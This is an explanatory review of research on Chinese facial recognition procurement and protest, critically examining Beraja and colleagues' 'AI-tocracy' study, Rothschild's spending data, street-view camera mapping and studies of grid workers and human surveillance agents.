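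The procedure splits the data at random into ten parts and selects the predictors for each part using the other nine. The split depends on an arbitrary starting number, the seed, which Beraja and colleagues set to 1 throughout. When they tried the first 100 seeds, the median estimate was 0.241 and their published figure was at the 87th percentile, so the median is the better figure to remember. They suggest that the weather estimate exceeds the ordinary one because errors in the news data make the ordinary estimate too small, or because unrest caused by weather is concentrated in prefectures with little AI, which may buy more in response. Both explanations are plausible, but about three quarters of the gap disappears at the median seed, which leaves little to explain. A simpler set of weather variables and two other estimation methods also gave significant results between 0.20 and 0.40, so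 the finding of a positive effect doesn't depend on the seed alone.

The instrument is valid only if weather on days of unrest affects purchases solely through unrest. Mellon's general objection to weather instruments applies here because Beraja and colleagues count "smart city" and urban management offices among the public security buyers. A storm that floods the streets could lead such an office to order a monitoring platform even if nobody has protested. The results give some reason for this concern, since the predictor that LASSO selected most often was thunder on days of unrest elsewhere, and its weight was positive. The instrument therefore seems to capture storms that accompany more unrest, perhaps because they cause hardship and officials respond poorly, rather than sunshine that brings people out to march.

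The researchers tested whether weather affected purchases directly by running LASSO on weather without the marker for unrest elsewhere. LASSO found no weather variable that predicted purchases. Controlling for local income and tax revenue, which storms might also affect, made no difference. This is good evidence against a strong direct effect, but it doesn't rule out a weak one, because LASSO is designed to discard weak predictors.

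The test also shows how much the method depends on the marker for unrest elsewhere, which has nothing to do with local weather. Suppose that one prefecture has thunder on 10 days every quarter and another never has any. If there is unrest elsewhere on 30% of days in a calm quarter and 90% in a tense one, the thundery prefecture has 3 days that combine the two in the calm quarter and 9 in the tense one. Its predicted unrest triples although its weather is unchanged, while the other prefecture's stays the same. Controlling for lasting differences between prefectures and for national changes does not remove this pattern. If the thundery south of China bought more facial recognition in tense quarters for some other reason, such as its technology industry, the method would attribute the purchases to unrest. Controls for income and revenue address part of this problem. Allowing thundery and dry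 prefectures to follow separate paths over time would be a more direct check.

### More cameras and fewer recruits

Police also buy more surveillance cameras after unrest, and Beraja and colleagues argue from this that police do not buy facial recognition mainly to impress their superiors. One standard deviation more unrest is associated with 0.44 standard deviations more cameras in the next quarter, or 0.59 when weather is used as an instrument for unrest. The lower estimate amounts to about 5,500 cameras, while the average prefecture bought around 2,100 a quarter. Where a contract did not state the number of cameras, the researchers estimated it from the price.

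The response is about twice as large for cameras as for facial recognition, so unrest seems to lead to more digital surveillance in general, including AI surveillance.

The change in police hiring is less certain. Beraja and colleagues measured it using job listings that a private training company collects. In prefectures with one standard deviation more facial recognition contracts, police hired about 6 fewer people the next year, compared with an average of 59, but this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The share of desk jobs among new recruits rose by 4 to 5 percentage points, and this result is clearer. Departments may have turned to technology because they lacked money for staff, rather than hiring fewer people because software saved labour. Neither hiring result uses the weather instrument to rule this out.

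### Violent protest and surveillance spending

Rothschild (2024) reached a similar conclusion about unrest from different data in *Protest and repression in China's digital surveillance state*, which measured county-level spending on digital surveillance of all kinds, AI or not. The protest data come from social media posts, in which software identified collective action from text and images. The sample covers Anhui, Gansu, Hebei and Yunnan provinces and the cities of Beijing and Tianjin.

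Counties with many protests tended to increase their surveillance spending. They spent significantly more after violent protests, but the protesters' demands made no significant difference.

Rothschild found that governments reacted to the size of a protest and to violence, which suggests they were concerned with order. A government that bought surveillance to learn about people's complaints might be expected to react differently to unpaid wages and to seized land. Local officials have strong reasons to care about order, because under the "one-vote veto" rules, which date from 1992, a serious failure to maintain it can cancel out an official's other achievements in the yearly assessment.

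But some protests turn violent because police charge a peaceful crowd, and police forces that tend to do this may also be more likely to buy surveillance. In that case, the county's style of policing would explain both the violence and the spending.

Rothschild's study strengthens the case that unrest drives purchases, mainly because its protest data have different gaps from the other study's. Journalists miss small protests that people post about online, while censors delete posts about events that foreign media may still report. A flaw in one source is therefore unlikely to explain why both studies found the same result. Both studies, however, rely on the contracts that Chinese governments choose to publish.

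### Are these really facial recognition contracts?

Rothschild objects to how Beraja and colleagues define public security contracts. Their definition includes all contracts with local police, border control, national security units and urban management offices. Many of these contracts, perhaps most, pay for things unrelated to surveillance, such as office supplies, assistants and building work.

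Beraja and colleagues count only police contracts with firms on their list of facial recognition producers. This excludes purchases from stationers and most builders, but it includes ordinary cameras or a door-entry system that a police station buys from Hikvision. Their measure therefore covers public security contracts with firms that make facial recognition, even when the contract is for something else.

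Data from ChinaFile, the Asia Society's online magazine, give a rough sense of how much wider. Its reporters analysed some 76,000 notices about government surveillance purchases from 2004 to May 2020. Among notices announcing the winner of a contract, about 350 used the phrase "human face" in 2018 and 470 in 2019. By comparison, the 28,023 contracts average 4,000 a year. The counts are not directly comparable, since a short notice may omit the phrase and ChinaFile's collection may be incomplete. Even so, the difference suggests that facial recognition was not the main item in many of the contracts.

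If police order door-entry systems at a steady rate regardless of unrest, misclassifying those contracts adds noise and makes the standardised effect look smaller. Misclassification would exaggerate the effect if police ordered more of these systems after unrest, for example to secure a station that a crowd had attacked.

The other checks help only a little. Camera purchases rise after unrest, but they would also rise if the county gave the police more money for everything. Firms that won these contracts after unrest went on to write more surveillance software for government customers, which is stronger evidence because it would be hard to explain if the contracts were for unrelated goods such as furniture. Nobody seems to have run the most useful test, which is to see whether police purchases from firms that have nothing to do with surveillance also rise after unrest. That would show whether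 unrest leads to bigger police budgets in general or leads police to choose surveillance in particular.

### From a contract to a working system

A contract shows which firm an agency agreed to pay and when it agreed. Contracts are good evidence of intent, and officials have little reason to hide them. Rothschild notes that the Chinese press often celebrates surveillance projects, for example by reporting that one had helped police catch a murder suspect in 14 hours. Records of spending are less complete. ChinaFile found the total hard to reconstruct because so many agencies buy equipment and the state tends to withhold information.

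A purchase does not show that anyone installed the equipment, connected it to a database of faces or used it against a protester. ChinaFile warns that purchases are a poor guide to what officials install and how well it works. Many of the procurement notices it read were for software to connect local systems that could not yet exchange data.

The size of a purchase can also be misleading, because few of the cameras may be meant for facial recognition. Chongxin county in Gansu sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019, but only five were explicitly compatible with facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists. In the same year Xiqiao, a town in Guangdong of about 300,000 people, planned to add 300 facial recognition cameras to more than 1,100 older ones. Counting contracts can make the two places look the same. Police can also run facial recognition on footage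 from any camera with a high enough resolution, so the line between the two kinds of camera is not fixed.

By 2019, buying surveillance equipment was common. The number of procurement notices grew by nearly 1,900% between 2010 and 2019, according to ChinaFile, and at least 998 counties, a third of the total, bought some equipment in 2019 alone. Dividing China into places with and without surveillance would therefore have made little sense by then, so researchers can only compare how much police had bought and when.

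### Why the raw correlation misleads

Unrest leads to purchases, and probably to arrests as well, so prefectures with more surveillance would tend to have more repression even if the equipment did nothing, as in the invented town of Easton. Researchers could also make the opposite error and credit the equipment with a fall in protest that would have happened anyway. This error could also be large. Beraja and colleagues found that unrest in one quarter predicts unrest in the next, with a coefficient of 0.30. A prefecture with 10 more events than usual in spring will on average have 3 more than usual in summer, which is also when its police sign the extra contracts. A researcher who follows that prefecture from spring to summer may conclude that the equipment cut its excess unrest by 70%, even if it had no effect.

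## Does facial recognition reduce protest in Chinese prefectures?

Police buy facial recognition after unrest, and unrest tends to subside after a bad quarter whatever they buy, so Beraja and colleagues write that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of purchases on later unrest. They ask the narrower question of whether, when the weather makes unrest more likely, less of it occurs in prefectures whose police already hold many facial recognition contracts.

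Flood walls pose the same problem. Towns build them where rivers overflow, so towns with walls may well have more floods than towns without. A better test of whether the walls work is to compare how much damage the same heavy rain does in towns with and without them.

### The regression

For prefecture i in quarter t, the equation is

Unrest(i,t) = β₁ AI(i,t−1) + β₂ Weather(i,t) + β₃ Weather(i,t) × AI(i,t−1) + α(t) + γ(i) + δ(t)X(i) + ε(i,t)

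- Unrest is the number of reported protests, demands and threats.
- AI is the stock of facial recognition contracts that the prefecture's public security agencies had signed by the end of the previous quarter. Because the stock is a quarter old, this quarter's unrest cannot have caused it.
- Weather is "conducive weather", the number of events that the LASSO procedure predicts from local weather and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day.
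- α removes anything that affected the whole country in a given quarter, and γ removes lasting differences between prefectures.
- δX lets unrest follow different paths over time in prefectures with different GDP, population or government revenue, and ε is whatever remains.

Unrest, AI and weather are each scaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. β₂ is therefore the effect on unrest of a one-standard-deviation rise in conducive weather where police hold an average stock of AI contracts. β₃ is how much that effect changes with each extra standard deviation of AI. If AI suppresses unrest, β₃ should be negative.

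### A quarter less unrest from the same weather

Beraja and colleagues estimate β₂ at 0.918 and β₃ at −0.227. Each standard deviation of AI thus removes about a quarter of the weather's effect. Since one standard deviation of unrest is 18.5 events, the estimates also convert into events:

| Police AI stock | Unrest added by a one-unit rise in conducive weather | In events per quarter |
|---|---|---|
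| Average | 0.918 standard deviations | 17.0 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.691 | 12.8 |
| Two standard deviations above average | 0.465 | 8.6 |

The average prefecture has only 2.4 events a quarter, so few prefectures could see a swing of 17. As with the purchases, the estimate may depend heavily on a handful of prefectures with very high counts.

The estimate of β₃ is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.115. It is significant only at the 10% level in the versions that control for GDP or government revenue, and at the 5% level in those that control for population or for all three. This difference is minor, because the ratio of the estimate to its standard error only varies between 1.96 and 2.13. In the GDP version, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about −0.45, or from almost no effect to roughly halving the weather's effect.

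Beraja and colleagues illustrate the result with a graph that compares prefectures two standard deviations above the average stock with prefectures two below it. The lower group may not exist, because police cannot hold fewer than zero contracts and the standard deviation of new contracts per quarter (3.5) is twice the average (1.7). If the accumulated stock is similarly lopsided, a prefecture with no contracts is less than one standard deviation below the average. The graph would then actually compare ordinary prefectures with a few that have very large stocks.

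### Less sensitive to weather, or less unrest?

In MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, Martin Beraja said the result "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest." However, the regression shows that unrest responds less to the weather where police hold more AI, which could be true without unrest being lower overall.

β₁ estimates AI's average effect on unrest across all quarters, because conducive weather averages zero on this scale. It is −0.008, or about 0.15 fewer events per quarter. With all the controls, it shrinks to −0.002 and is no longer significant. These averages are tiny because the model predicts that AI reduces unrest in conducive weather and increases it in less conducive weather. When the weather is one standard deviation less conducive than usual, the model predicts that an extra standard deviation of AI adds about four events.

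Beraja and colleagues point out that the estimated increase in protests during calm weather is not statistically significant. The increase probably comes from fitting a straight line to counts that cannot fall below zero. A model in which AI reduces protests by some percentage would suit such data better and would not force the two lines to cross.

β₁ is also the part of the equation that the weather does nothing to protect from bias. Police buy AI where there is unrest, which would push β₁ upwards and could hide a real reduction. Unrest subsiding after a bad quarter would push it downwards. The study therefore gives some evidence that AI limits surges of unrest and hardly any about how much unrest it prevents in total.

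### Cameras with and without software

Beraja and colleagues test whether cameras make the software more effective by replacing the AI stock with the AI stock multiplied by the stock of surveillance cameras. The interaction with weather is −0.569 (standard error 0.228), and the weather effect is 0.911. In a prefecture one standard deviation above average on this combined measure, the effect of weather on protest would be about 62% smaller, which they round to a half.

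The combined measure also has its own positive coefficient, 0.246. In average weather, prefectures with one standard deviation more AI and cameras have about 4.5 more events a quarter. The model predicts a reduction only when the weather is clearly more conducive to protest than usual. The most likely reason for the positive coefficient is that police bought the AI and cameras after unrest, which would mean the regression still contains reverse causality.

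The size of the combined effect is also hard to interpret. The measure multiplies the stocks of cameras and software, so places with a lot of both, presumably the largest cities, dominate it. The regression includes this product but neither stock separately, so it cannot establish that cameras and software work better together than software does alone.

The number of cameras alone makes no detectable difference. In the appendix, Beraja and colleagues estimate its interaction with weather at +0.057, with a standard error of 0.079. This rules out a reduction of more than about 0.10, which is less than half of the estimate for AI. It is the study's best evidence that the effect comes from identifying people rather than just filming them. But some of the camera counts are estimates, and errors in them tend to push the result towards zero.

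### What the checks rule out

Something other than AI may explain why protest responds less to weather in prefectures with more AI. Beraja and colleagues test several alternatives by substituting each for the AI stock.

| What the prefecture has more of | Change in the weather's effect per standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Police AI contracts | −0.227 | 0.115 |
| Police AI contracts × cameras | −0.569 | 0.228 |
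| Cameras | +0.057 | 0.079 |
| AI contracts of other agencies | −0.044 | 0.030 |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | −0.011 | 0.019 |
| Leader's promotion prospects | −0.015 | 0.016 |

AI contracts with the other agencies, which are public bodies such as hospitals, schools and state banks, only weakly predict less unrest. If AI contracts were just a sign of a modern, well-run local government, and cities with such governments had less unrest, these contracts should predict less unrest as well as police contracts do.

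Past unrest could matter because people who have protested before may be readier to do so again, or because police have since cracked down by other means. The estimate for unrest in the previous quarter is close to zero and fairly precise, so recent unrest is unlikely to matter. But police accumulate contracts over years, so older unrest could matter too. In a March 2022 draft, Beraja and colleagues also tried unrest from two quarters earlier, but that estimate (−0.082, standard error 0.142) is too imprecise to rule out a considerable effect.

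Police could also have hired more officers after unrest, and those officers, rather than the software, could have reduced later protest. When Beraja and colleagues let the weather's effect on protest vary with past police hiring as well as with AI, the AI estimate barely changes, from −0.266 to −0.272. This check accounts for new recruits but not for overtime, informants or officers moved from other duties.

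The last alternative explanation is that city leaders with good prospects of promotion might both buy AI and suppress unrest in other ways. Beraja and colleagues estimate each leader's prospects from age, time in office and rank, and find that they make no difference. This check is hard to compare with the main result, because the weather's own effect is 0.57 instead of 0.92 and its standard error is a tenth as large. The sample or the scale must be different.

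### Police contracts against hospital contracts

The most important of these checks is the comparison with other agencies. Beraja and colleagues say the effect appears only for police contracts, because the estimate for police contracts is statistically significant and the estimate for other agencies is not. They report no test of whether the two estimates differ, and a difference in significance does not show that they do.

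The published figures allow a rough test of the gap between −0.227 and −0.044, which is 0.18. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 0.12. The gap would then be 1.5 times its standard error, well short of significance. In the other three versions the ratio is between 1.5 and 1.7. The estimates are not independent, since they come from the same prefectures, but their correlation would have to be about 0.8 for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. The police effect is probably larger, since its estimate is five times the size, but the data do not establish this firmly. A single regression with both kinds of contract would be a better test.

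The number of hospital and school contracts used in the comparison is also uncertain. Beraja and colleagues report a total of 6,557, but their average of 2.3 per prefecture per quarter implies almost 19,000.

### Weather is close to random, but the AI stock is not

The flood wall comparison also has a weakness, because towns with walls may have better drains. If they do, the same rain would do less damage there even without the walls, and the comparison would overstate the walls' effect.

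The study has the same weakness. The weather's effect on unrest is fairly safe from reverse causality, but police decide how much AI to buy, so prefectures with large and small stocks may differ in other ways. Comparing the weather's effect in the two groups measures the effect of AI only if none of those other differences also changes how people react to weather.

Suppose storms hit both invented towns, Easton and Weston. Easton is richer, repairs its roads within days and compensates flooded households, so a storm adds 2 protests there and 8 in Weston. Easton's police also have more AI, because richer towns spend more in general. In the regression, AI appears to prevent 6 protests, although it prevented none.

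Controlling for GDP does not solve this. The GDP control lets richer prefectures have more or less unrest in each quarter, but it does not let storms matter less there. That would require a term multiplying weather by GDP, which the regression lacks. Storms could plausibly matter less in richer prefectures, because the weather index depends heavily on thunder and may capture hardship after storms. The weak result for hospital and school contracts is somewhat reassuring, since a rich city would buy more of those too.

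Changes over time could also bias the estimate, because a stock of contracts can only grow and prefectures therefore have their largest stocks in the last years of the data. If unrest became less sensitive to weather everywhere between 2014 and 2019, for instance because people moved their complaints online, the change could appear in the regression as an effect of AI. Contracts with other agencies also grew steadily, and here too their weak estimate counts against this explanation. Letting the weather's effect vary from year to year would test it directly.

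Other security spending is the main alternative explanation that the checks do not rule out. Xu found that security budgets grew after the Golden Shield, so police who buy AI may well be buying much else. New recruits and cameras do not seem to explain the result, but informants, patrols and detention might.

AI could also reduce unrest without repression. The "smart city" offices among the buyers may use their monitoring platforms to clear floods and reopen roads, which would leave fewer people with a reason to protest. In the 2022 draft, Beraja and colleagues excluded buyers whose purpose was ambiguous when they studied software firms, but not when they studied unrest.

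### Fewer events or fewer reports

The outcome is unrest that journalists reported, so censorship is a rival explanation wherever it increases along with AI. Suppose a storm raises the number of events from 4 to 12 in each of two prefectures, and officials in one keep a quarter of events out of the news. Reported events then rise from 4 to 12 in the uncensored prefecture and from 3 to 9 in the censored one. The storm's effect appears a quarter smaller in the censored prefecture, which is the size of the estimated effect of AI, even though both prefectures had the same number of events.

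The database draws on more than 100 news sources that cover China and counts an event once, no matter how many of them report it. To hide an event completely, officials would have to keep it out of every source. That is hard for a large protest but easy for a small one that only a single local outlet would have covered.

As they did for purchases, Beraja and colleagues say the result holds for protests, demands and threats alike, but the estimates in their appendix are less uniform. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI reduces the weather's effect on protests by about a third, and this estimate is significant at the 10% level or better in all four versions. The reduction for threats is also about a third, but it is imprecise and significant in only two versions. For demands, the reduction is 5%, with a standard error nearly three times as large.

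The study's result for protests is what one would expect if facial recognition works by identifying people in crowds, since people can demand aid or a change of policy without gathering in one. But officials would also have more reason to hide a protest than a demand, so underreporting could produce the same pattern.

The study also has no data on arrests. Beraja and colleagues give only anecdotal accounts of police using the technology to pick out new faces at a protest, follow suspicious people and deter others from joining. If police prevented a protest, the data would show only that no protest took place. The finding is therefore not direct evidence on whether police coerced more people. One way to find out would be to match the prisoner records that Xu used to prefectures' AI contracts.

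### An earlier draft found twice the effect

In the March 2022 draft, Beraja and colleagues estimated β₃ at −0.498 and concluded that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI halves the weather's effect on unrest. In the published article, the reduction is a quarter. Between the two versions, they changed the set of weather variables, how they selected them and how they calculated standard errors. In the draft, they also tried a simpler index based only on rain and thunder. With that index, AI reduces the weather's effect by 42%, but the index predicts unrest far less well.

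The effect has the same direction in all three cases, which supports the finding. Its size is evidently sensitive to choices that have nothing to do with policing, so "a quarter" is better read as one estimate from a wide range. The published index also depends on how the data were randomly split, and the choice of split made a considerable difference to the estimate for purchases. Beraja and colleagues did not report trying other splits for this result.

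The two versions also defined "conducive weather" differently. It was mainly strong wind in the draft and mainly thunder in the published article, yet the effect on unrest was almost the same (0.99 and 0.92). Both indices use the marker for days with unrest elsewhere in China, which may account for much of the effect. If so, β₃ partly measures whether prefectures with more AI are less affected by tense periods in the country as a whole. This would still be interesting, but national tension is not random in the way weather is.

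The draft includes another test, which the published article leaves out of its section on unrest. Beraja and colleagues tested whether AI stops unrest from spreading between prefectures, using weather to predict unrest in one and measuring the effect on others nearby. Within 500 kilometres, nearby unrest raised local unrest by 0.004, and each standard deviation of AI changed this effect by −0.021. Taken literally, with one standard deviation more AI, nearby unrest would reduce local unrest by about four times as much as it would otherwise have increased it, which is hard to explain.

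### From calmer prefectures to a stronger regime

The title *AI-tocracy* refers to a cycle in which AI helps an autocratic government stay in control and government contracts help AI firms innovate. For the second half, Beraja and colleagues found that firms produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49%, in the two years after their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. The evidence for the first half is the interaction between weather and AI.

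Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto who was not involved in the study, told MIT News that it was "excellent and important" and that it documented the cycle. His comment is an expert's opinion of the article, not a reanalysis of its data. Other researchers could use the public data to add the missing terms and vary the random split. Beraja and colleagues later studied Chinese exports of facial recognition, which is a separate question from whether it works in China.

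*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, makes a more general objection. It argues that autocrats cannot use AI to learn what their subjects really think, because the systems learn from the evasive and censored signals that frightened people give. This applies more to software that predicts loyalty than to facial recognition, which can match a face with an identity photograph whatever the person believes. The essay also argues that misidentifying innocent people harms a regime politically, and this does apply to facial recognition. If wrongful matches provoked protests in the prefecture where they happened, and journalists reported those protests, the estimate by Beraja and colleagues already includes them.

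Beraja and colleagues claim less than their title implies. In a footnote, they decline to credit AI with most of China's political stability, adding "(yet)", and describe it as supplying one component of the state's capacity for coercion. Even this goes somewhat beyond their design, which compares prefectures with one another and removes any change common to the whole country. If AI moved protests from well-equipped prefectures to poorly equipped ones, the regression would still show that AI reduced protest. And if protest doubled everywhere for reasons unrelated to surveillance, the quarter effects α(t) would absorb much of the increase, so AI could appear to reduce protest in a prefecture that had more protests than before.

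## Cameras, algorithms and neighbourhood workers in Chinese cities

Beraja and colleagues compare entire prefectures, so their results can't show where in a city protest declines, or how much of the work is done by people rather than software. Three newer projects look more closely. One maps cameras street by street, another studies purchases of equipment for tracking the state's own neighbourhood workers, and a third compares such workers with cameras. So far only abstracts and short summaries of the results are public. They give the direction of the effects but not their size, and include little detail about the research designs, so the findings are provisional.

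### Deterring a crowd or stopping its organisers

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper on the programme of the American Sociological Association's August 2026 meeting, argues that studies of surveillance and protest disagree partly because they group together technologies that work in different ways. Visible cameras deter people, who may restrain themselves or gather elsewhere. Facial recognition lets police identify people in footage and pre-empt a protest by approaching its organisers before a crowd forms.

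Cameras that deter protesters should reduce protest nearby, while cameras that help police pre-empt protests should reduce it across the city. Suppose laid-off workers plan to gather at their factory gate. A camera above the gate may persuade some of them to stay at home and others to meet round the corner, even if nobody watches the footage. Police who want to pre-empt the protest would use earlier footage to identify who has been leading the meetings and visit them the night before, so moving the protest round the corner would not help.

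Pre-emption is also clearly targeted, preventive repression, whereas a camera that deters people involves at most an implied threat. This threat may weaken with time, like the effect on everyday compliance that Chen and Zhan studied.

Deterrence and pre-emption are harder to tell apart in practice. Facial recognition can deter people as well as help police pre-empt protest, because people have more to fear from a camera if they believe software will identify them. Either mechanism could reduce protest across a city, so showing that police had pre-empted protests would take records of visits, warnings or short detentions.

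### Mapping cameras from street photographs

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* uses image-recognition software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view photographs from 577,637 locations in China, about 14 per location. It links the resulting map to 136,330 protests with known coordinates and to data on which cities had bought facial recognition.

Photographs are better evidence than contracts that cameras were installed. But they miss cameras in lobbies and courtyards, and they rarely show whether a camera belongs to the police or to a shop. They also show that a camera was there on a particular day but not when it was installed, which matters because a camera cannot have prevented a protest that happened before its installation.

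Cities with more facial recognition capacity had fewer protests, and the association was strongest where cameras were densest. Camera density alone had no reliable association with the number of protests in a city, which agrees with the null result for cameras alone that Beraja and colleagues obtained from purchase contracts. (Cameras may do more against crime, which fell faster in Chinese cities with denser networks, as Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found.)

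Within cities, cameras did reduce protests in the most heavily monitored places, but only up to 200 metres away. Between 200 and 400 metres there were signs that protests had increased, and beyond 400 metres there was no effect. The paper's explanation is that cameras move protests by a block or so without changing the city's total.

### How displacement misleads

Displacement can make a purely local effect look citywide. In a hypothetical district where protests are spread evenly, the ring between 200 and 400 metres from a camera has three times the area of the circle inside it, so it starts with three times as many protests. The camera then pushes four protests a year from the circle into the ring, leaving the total unchanged.

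| Distance from the camera | Protests before | Protests after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 metres | 10 | 6 | −40% |
| 200–400 metres | 30 | 34 | +13% |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 0% |

The cameras prevent no protests, but a researcher who looks only at the circle finds a 40% fall. If the city has 50 such places, the researcher would likely conclude that cameras prevent 200 protests a year.

Using the ring as the comparison group makes the error worse. Protests in the ring rose by 13%, so the researcher would conclude that the circle would have had 11.3 protests without the camera instead of 10. The estimated number of prevented protests rises from 4 to 5.3 because the method counts part of the displacement as prevention.

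Displacement is also hard to detect because protests that leave a small area spread out over a larger one. In the example, a 40% fall in the smaller area produces a rise of only 13% in the larger one. Had the four protests moved to somewhere between 400 metres and a kilometre away, they would have added only 2% to the roughly 210 protests already there, which no study of this kind could distinguish from chance. This may be why the evidence for displacement at 200 to 400 metres is only suggestive. For the same reason, finding no effect beyond 400 metres does not rule out longer moves.

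The null result for whole cities does not prove displacement either. If the most heavily monitored places have 5% of a city's protests and cameras cut protest there by 40%, the city's total falls by only 2% even if nobody goes elsewhere. A study could easily miss such a change. Counting protests in the surrounding streets is a better test, and it should be most informative where protesters have a fixed target. Workers protesting over unpaid wages, for example, want their employer to see them, so they might cross the road but are unlikely to move to another district.

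Where police put cameras could bias the local estimate in either direction. If they choose places where protests tend to happen, such as squares and government offices, cameras will seem less effective than they are. But such places often have guards as well, so the estimate may overstate the cameras' effect by including protests that the guards prevented.

### Why the citywide result is still an association

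The citywide finding about facial recognition is stronger evidence for pre-emption than any of the local results, but it doesn't establish cause, because cities chose whether to buy the software. The abstract describes no outside source of variation like the weather that Beraja and colleagues used.

The likely direction of the bias depends on the comparison. If the paper compared different cities at one time, the software would look less effective than it was, because cities tend to buy it after unrest. Finding fewer protests anyway would strengthen the paper's case. If the paper followed each city over time, the software would look more effective than it was, because unrest tends to subside on its own.

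The larger effect in cities with many cameras also has more than one explanation. The paper attributes it to cameras and software complementing each other, because the software needs images to work on. This is plausible and fits the prefecture study, where the combined measure of software and cameras had the largest estimate. But if the purchase indicator only records whether a city has bought facial recognition, a metropolis with 100 contracts counts the same as a small city with one. Since the metropolis also has more cameras, the effect would look larger in cities with many cameras simply because they bought more software.

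Finally, other security spending could explain the fall in protest, as it could in the prefecture study. Two of the new projects suggest that spending on neighbourhood staff matters a good deal.

### The principal-agent problem

Chinese cities divide neighbourhoods into small areas called grids, often of about 10,000 square metres, and assign workers to watch each one. Grid workers visit households, report problems and mediate disputes. Their superiors depend on them because somebody has to act on facial recognition alerts.

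Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The city government (the principal) relies on grid workers (the agents) whose interests differ from its own and whose effort it can't fully observe. Persuading an angry neighbour not to protest is unpleasant and sometimes risky, and knocking on doors is dull, so workers may skip visits and report that they made them.

The Diplomat (2023) reported that security guards at Chinese passenger checkpoints often could not see inside the bags that passengers opened, and did not try to. At rush hour they gave up checking altogether, and in several cases they tried to stop people from putting their bags on the scanner.

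Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, argues that the Chinese government has solved the problem by using digital surveillance on its own staff. In what Zhang calls a "two-layer panopticon", the government monitors both citizens and the staff who watch them. Grid workers must carry phones that report their location in real time, and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities also buy body cameras and "smart platforms" that use AI. Much of this staff surveillance, such as tracking a phone's location, doesn't require AI.

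Phone tracking might change workers' behaviour by making skipped patrols easier to detect. In an invented example, a worker who skips a patrol saves effort worth 30 yuan but is fined 100 yuan if caught. If supervisors catch one skipped patrol in ten, the expected fine is 10 yuan, so the worker gains by skipping. If phone tracking raises that to nine in ten, the expected fine is 90 yuan and the worker goes on patrol, even though the city has not raised the fine or hired more supervisors.

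Zhang and colleagues analysed 51,611 procurement contracts for surveillance of citizens and tracking of workers. Protests fell by a statistically significant amount in cities that began to monitor grid workers digitally, according to *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, a summary by Brown's Population Studies and Training Center. Zhang adds that the method also appeals to rulers because it is cheaper and easier than watching the entire population, and the public minds it less.

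The summary doesn't give the size of the decrease in protests or the comparison behind it, and something other than the tracking may explain the decrease. A city may start tracking its workers in the same year that it hires more of them or raises their pay. If the contracts run into the COVID-19 pandemic, local lockdowns could have kept people off the streets while cities were giving their grid workers new phones. Researchers could check for this by looking at contracts for tracking employees whose work has nothing to do with protest, such as bus drivers. If these contracts also coincided with fewer protests, the cause would be something else about the cities that buy such systems.

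Phone tracking can show that a worker was at a gate, but not whether the worker listened to anyone behind it. Workers measured this way may put their effort into what the platform counts. Shenzhen uses such measurement extensively. Its street-level workers have insecure contracts, receive tasks through a digital platform and answer for performance targets. *Exploring Shenzhen's state gig economy* (2026), from CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, describes this arrangement as a "state gig economy".

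### Human agents compared with cameras

In *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo 2024), the political scientist Zhaowen Guo asks whether people or cameras do more to contain unrest. The human side consists of patrols in red armbands, whom Guo observed and interviewed in Shaanxi province in 2023. They include grid workers, "stability maintenance information officers" and officers who oversee the "key population", people the authorities regard as a threat, such as former prisoners and past protesters.

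Most of these agents are trained locally by the police, have no formal government post and keep their jobs only if they perform well. Many neighbourhoods score them each month on a ten-point scale. Agents lose one point for neglecting patrol records, population data, propaganda work or visits to the key population, and two to five points for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action.

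This scale matters for Zhang's argument because tracking could make even the heaviest penalty more effective. That penalty is for a crowd outside a government office, which superiors can see without tracking. But an agent may work hard and still lose five points when a local factory closes, and location data let superiors tell bad luck from idleness.

In Guo's statistical analyses, human agents and cameras are both associated with fewer protests. Complaints are also significantly less likely to grow into unrest where there are more agents, but not where there are more cameras.

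Towns with more cameras can have fewer protests even if complaints there are just as likely to escalate, because the number of protests also depends on the number of complaints. If a town has 100 complaints and 10% escalate, it has 10 protests. Agents who talk people round may cut the share that escalates to 6%, which leaves 6 protests. If cameras leave the share at 10%, protests can fall to 6 only if complaints fall to 60. People who feel watched may complain less, or towns with many cameras may be richer and have less to complain about. Only the first explanation is an effect of the cameras, and the published results do not distinguish between the two.

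Guo's finding that cameras go with fewer protests also differs from the street-view study's null result for cities, but the two may measure different things. According to the Social Science Research Council's *2023 Data Fluencies Dissertation Grants*, Guo compiled the database of government investment in digital and human surveillance for a dissertation about rural China. Spending on rural cameras may also cover the software and staff behind them, which photographs of cameras on city streets don't show.

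Governments choose where to hire agents and where to buy equipment, which could bias Guo's comparison in either direction. Guo has listed a full article on the comparison, *Beyond Digital Dystopia*, as under revision for the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Guo's dissertation is under embargo until September 2029.

### Settling complaints and silencing people

Other researchers also find that Chinese control depends heavily on people. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in an interview with China Books Review (*Minxin Pei*, 2024) that China's advantage lies more in its human networks than in facial recognition. In *The Social Foundation of Digital Control*, Chen and Zhan (2025) compared four urban and rural communities during the pandemic, when China relied on health and travel codes to control movement. They found that even then, digital control worked only through local agents and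 their social ties.

In communist Poland, surveillance by the secret police seems to have provoked group protest, so human surveillance may not always calm people. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, the original article by Hager and Krakowski, attributes the protests to widespread anger and people's wish to show their true loyalties. Polish officers worked in secret, whereas Chinese grid workers wear vests or armbands and provide services as well as warnings. This may explain the different results, but no study has compared the two directly.

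Grid workers also provide services, which makes it harder to tell whether fewer protests mean more repression. *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China* (2023) reports that before the pandemic, their tasks included pest control, checking street lamps, settling quarrels between neighbours and supplying the certificates residents needed to claim pensions. Some gave free haircuts to the elderly. A worker who gets a delayed pension paid may prevent a protest without coercing anybody.

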